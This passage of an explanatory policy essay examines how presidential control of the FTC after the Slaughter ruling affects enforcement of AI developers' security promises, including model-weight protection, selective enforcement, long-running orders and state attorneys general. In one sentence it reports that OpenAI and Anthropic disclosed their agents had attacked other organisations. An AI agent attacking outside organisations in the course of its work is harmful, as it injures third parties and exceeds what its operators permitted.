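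A settlement without a fine is poor evidence of political influence on the FTC, though critics sometimes treat it as a sign of weakness. Zoom also paid nothing, when the FTC had a full set of commissioners from both parties. At the April hearing, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, complained that the FTC had settled with the dating companies Match and OkCupid without penalties or refunds. Ferguson and Meador both asked Congress at the same hearing to restore the FTC's power to recover consumers' money.

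So far, presidential control seems to have changed which legal theories the FTC will use more than whether it enforces the law at all. Nobody has shown publicly that the White House ordered or blocked a security case. Ferguson testified that no one in the administration had asked him to take up or drop a case. He also said he would follow the president's lawful orders and that he discussed policy questions facing the FTC with White House advisers. The FTC's *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) called the agency "the tip of the spear" for some of the administration's priorities.

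### Accountability to an elected president

The argument for presidential control is that voters don't elect the commissioners. If the FTC damages a company with a bad case or ignores a serious fraud, voters can hold the president responsible only if the president could have prevented it. Roberts added that freedom from the president often leaves an agency more obedient to Congress, which funds it. In NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, said that independent agencies had never really existed, because everything must belong to one of the three branches of government.

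The argument is particularly good for model weights. Their theft by a foreign government is a national security problem, and the president is responsible for the intelligence agencies that might detect it. He can order those agencies to help the FTC, while an independent commissioner could only ask. It would also be odd for the FTC to publish a complaint describing a developer's weaknesses while another part of the government was trying to hide those weaknesses from a foreign enemy.

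But voters can hold a president responsible only for decisions they can see. If the White House persuaded the FTC to drop a confidential inquiry into a favoured developer, the public would see nothing, just as if the developer had been innocent.

Commissioners from the other party used to provide some protection against this. They knew what the agency was doing and could publish dissents, as Slaughter and Rohit Chopra did over Zoom and Christine Wilson did over Drizly. Ferguson told the April hearing that dissenters are useful when a majority departs from the law, but that the current Commission hadn't had that problem. A commissioner in the majority is badly placed to judge that. The Court struck down the limit on removing commissioners but left in place the rule that no more than three can belong to one party. A president can still leave the other seats empty.

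### Selective enforcement

A president who controls the FTC could use it to protect friends or punish critics. Republicans accused Khan's FTC of punishing critics when it sent Twitter repeated demands after Elon Musk bought the company. Democrats now make the same accusation. At the April hearing, Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts accused Ferguson of using investigations against Trump's political enemies.

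Markey's supporters could point to a letter that Ferguson sent Apple in February 2026, after reports that Apple News favoured left-leaning sources. Ferguson warned that favouring them could break the FTC Act if it contradicted Apple's terms of service or if Apple failed to disclose it. Mondaq's account mentions no comparable warning to a service accused of favouring the right. One letter can't establish a pattern, but it shows how easily the agency can use deception law against a target chosen for political reasons, since most large companies have published many promises and an agency that wants to investigate one of them can usually find a promise to start from.

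The FTC could also enforce security promises selectively for political reasons. Suppose two AI developers both claim strict control over access to their model weights, but each lets 2,000 people copy them. The FTC could charge only the developer whose chief executive had criticised the president. Even though the charge would be true, bringing it for that reason would be an abuse. That developer would struggle to prove the motive, because courts give agencies wide freedom to choose whom to prosecute.

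The choice of OpenAI and Anthropic for the October demands has an innocent explanation, since both had disclosed that their agents attacked other organisations. When it examines the security of model weights, the FTC could reduce suspicion about its choice of targets by starting with a Section 6(b) study of every frontier developer and publishing its reasons for closing any case that followed, though a president could still tell it not to take these steps.

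### A 20-year order under several presidents

A 20-year order normally runs through parts of six presidential terms. It binds the company until it expires or the Commission changes it, so it stays in force when the president changes. But a new Commission decides whether to read the assessments, ask further questions and seek penalties, and it can cancel the order. The current Commission's decision on X's pending petition will show how willing it is to cancel a large company's long-standing security order.

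Some Republicans want shorter FTC orders in general. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, complained that the agency's "multi-decade orders" go far beyond correcting what a company did wrong. The ten-year orders for Nomad and Illuminate already reduce the burden, though they will still outlast the current administration.

Ignoring violations of an FTC order does less lasting damage than cancelling the order. The government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so a new administration could act on many of the violations its predecessor ignored. The company would also have had to keep paying for outside assessments, which the new Commission could demand to see. If the old Commission had cancelled the order, a later one would have to start again by proving a new violation, with no fine available.

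A developer might therefore comply carefully for a few years and then cut its security spending when a friendlier president took office. To make this harder, an order could require the assessor to send every report to the FTC automatically, not just the first. A Commission could ignore the reports, but the next one would still have them on file.

### State attorneys general

The president can't fire a state attorney general, and the ruling in *Slaughter* doesn't affect state consumer protection laws. States can often seek penalties for a first violation, and they bring security cases without the FTC. In July 2026, 42 attorneys general announced an $18 million settlement with a genealogy company over a breach that exposed the genetic data of 6.9 million customers. Several states are already suing OpenAI.

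States can't enforce the FTC's orders, so they couldn't preserve one that the agency had cancelled, but they can obtain their own. When 49 states settled with Marriott alongside the FTC, the company took on obligations to them that no president could remove. The same arrangement would better protect an AI developer's customers, particularly if the states' settlement included the FTC order's security duties as well as a payment.

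Most state attorneys general are elected politicians, so state enforcement can be selective too. An attorney general from one party may pursue a developer that one from the other party would leave alone. But there are 50 offices, so a developer would need political allies in many of them to avoid state enforcement entirely.

The states' weakness is technical, since they are even less likely than the FTC to employ specialists in chip security or to receive classified warnings about foreign spies. They could pool funds to hire a few experts for a joint investigation, which would be enough to check an access list or test a claim about encryption. But they would still depend on the federal government to evaluate a developer's claim that it can resist attacks by foreign governments, and the administration that controls the relevant intelligence has been trying to limit the states' role in AI.
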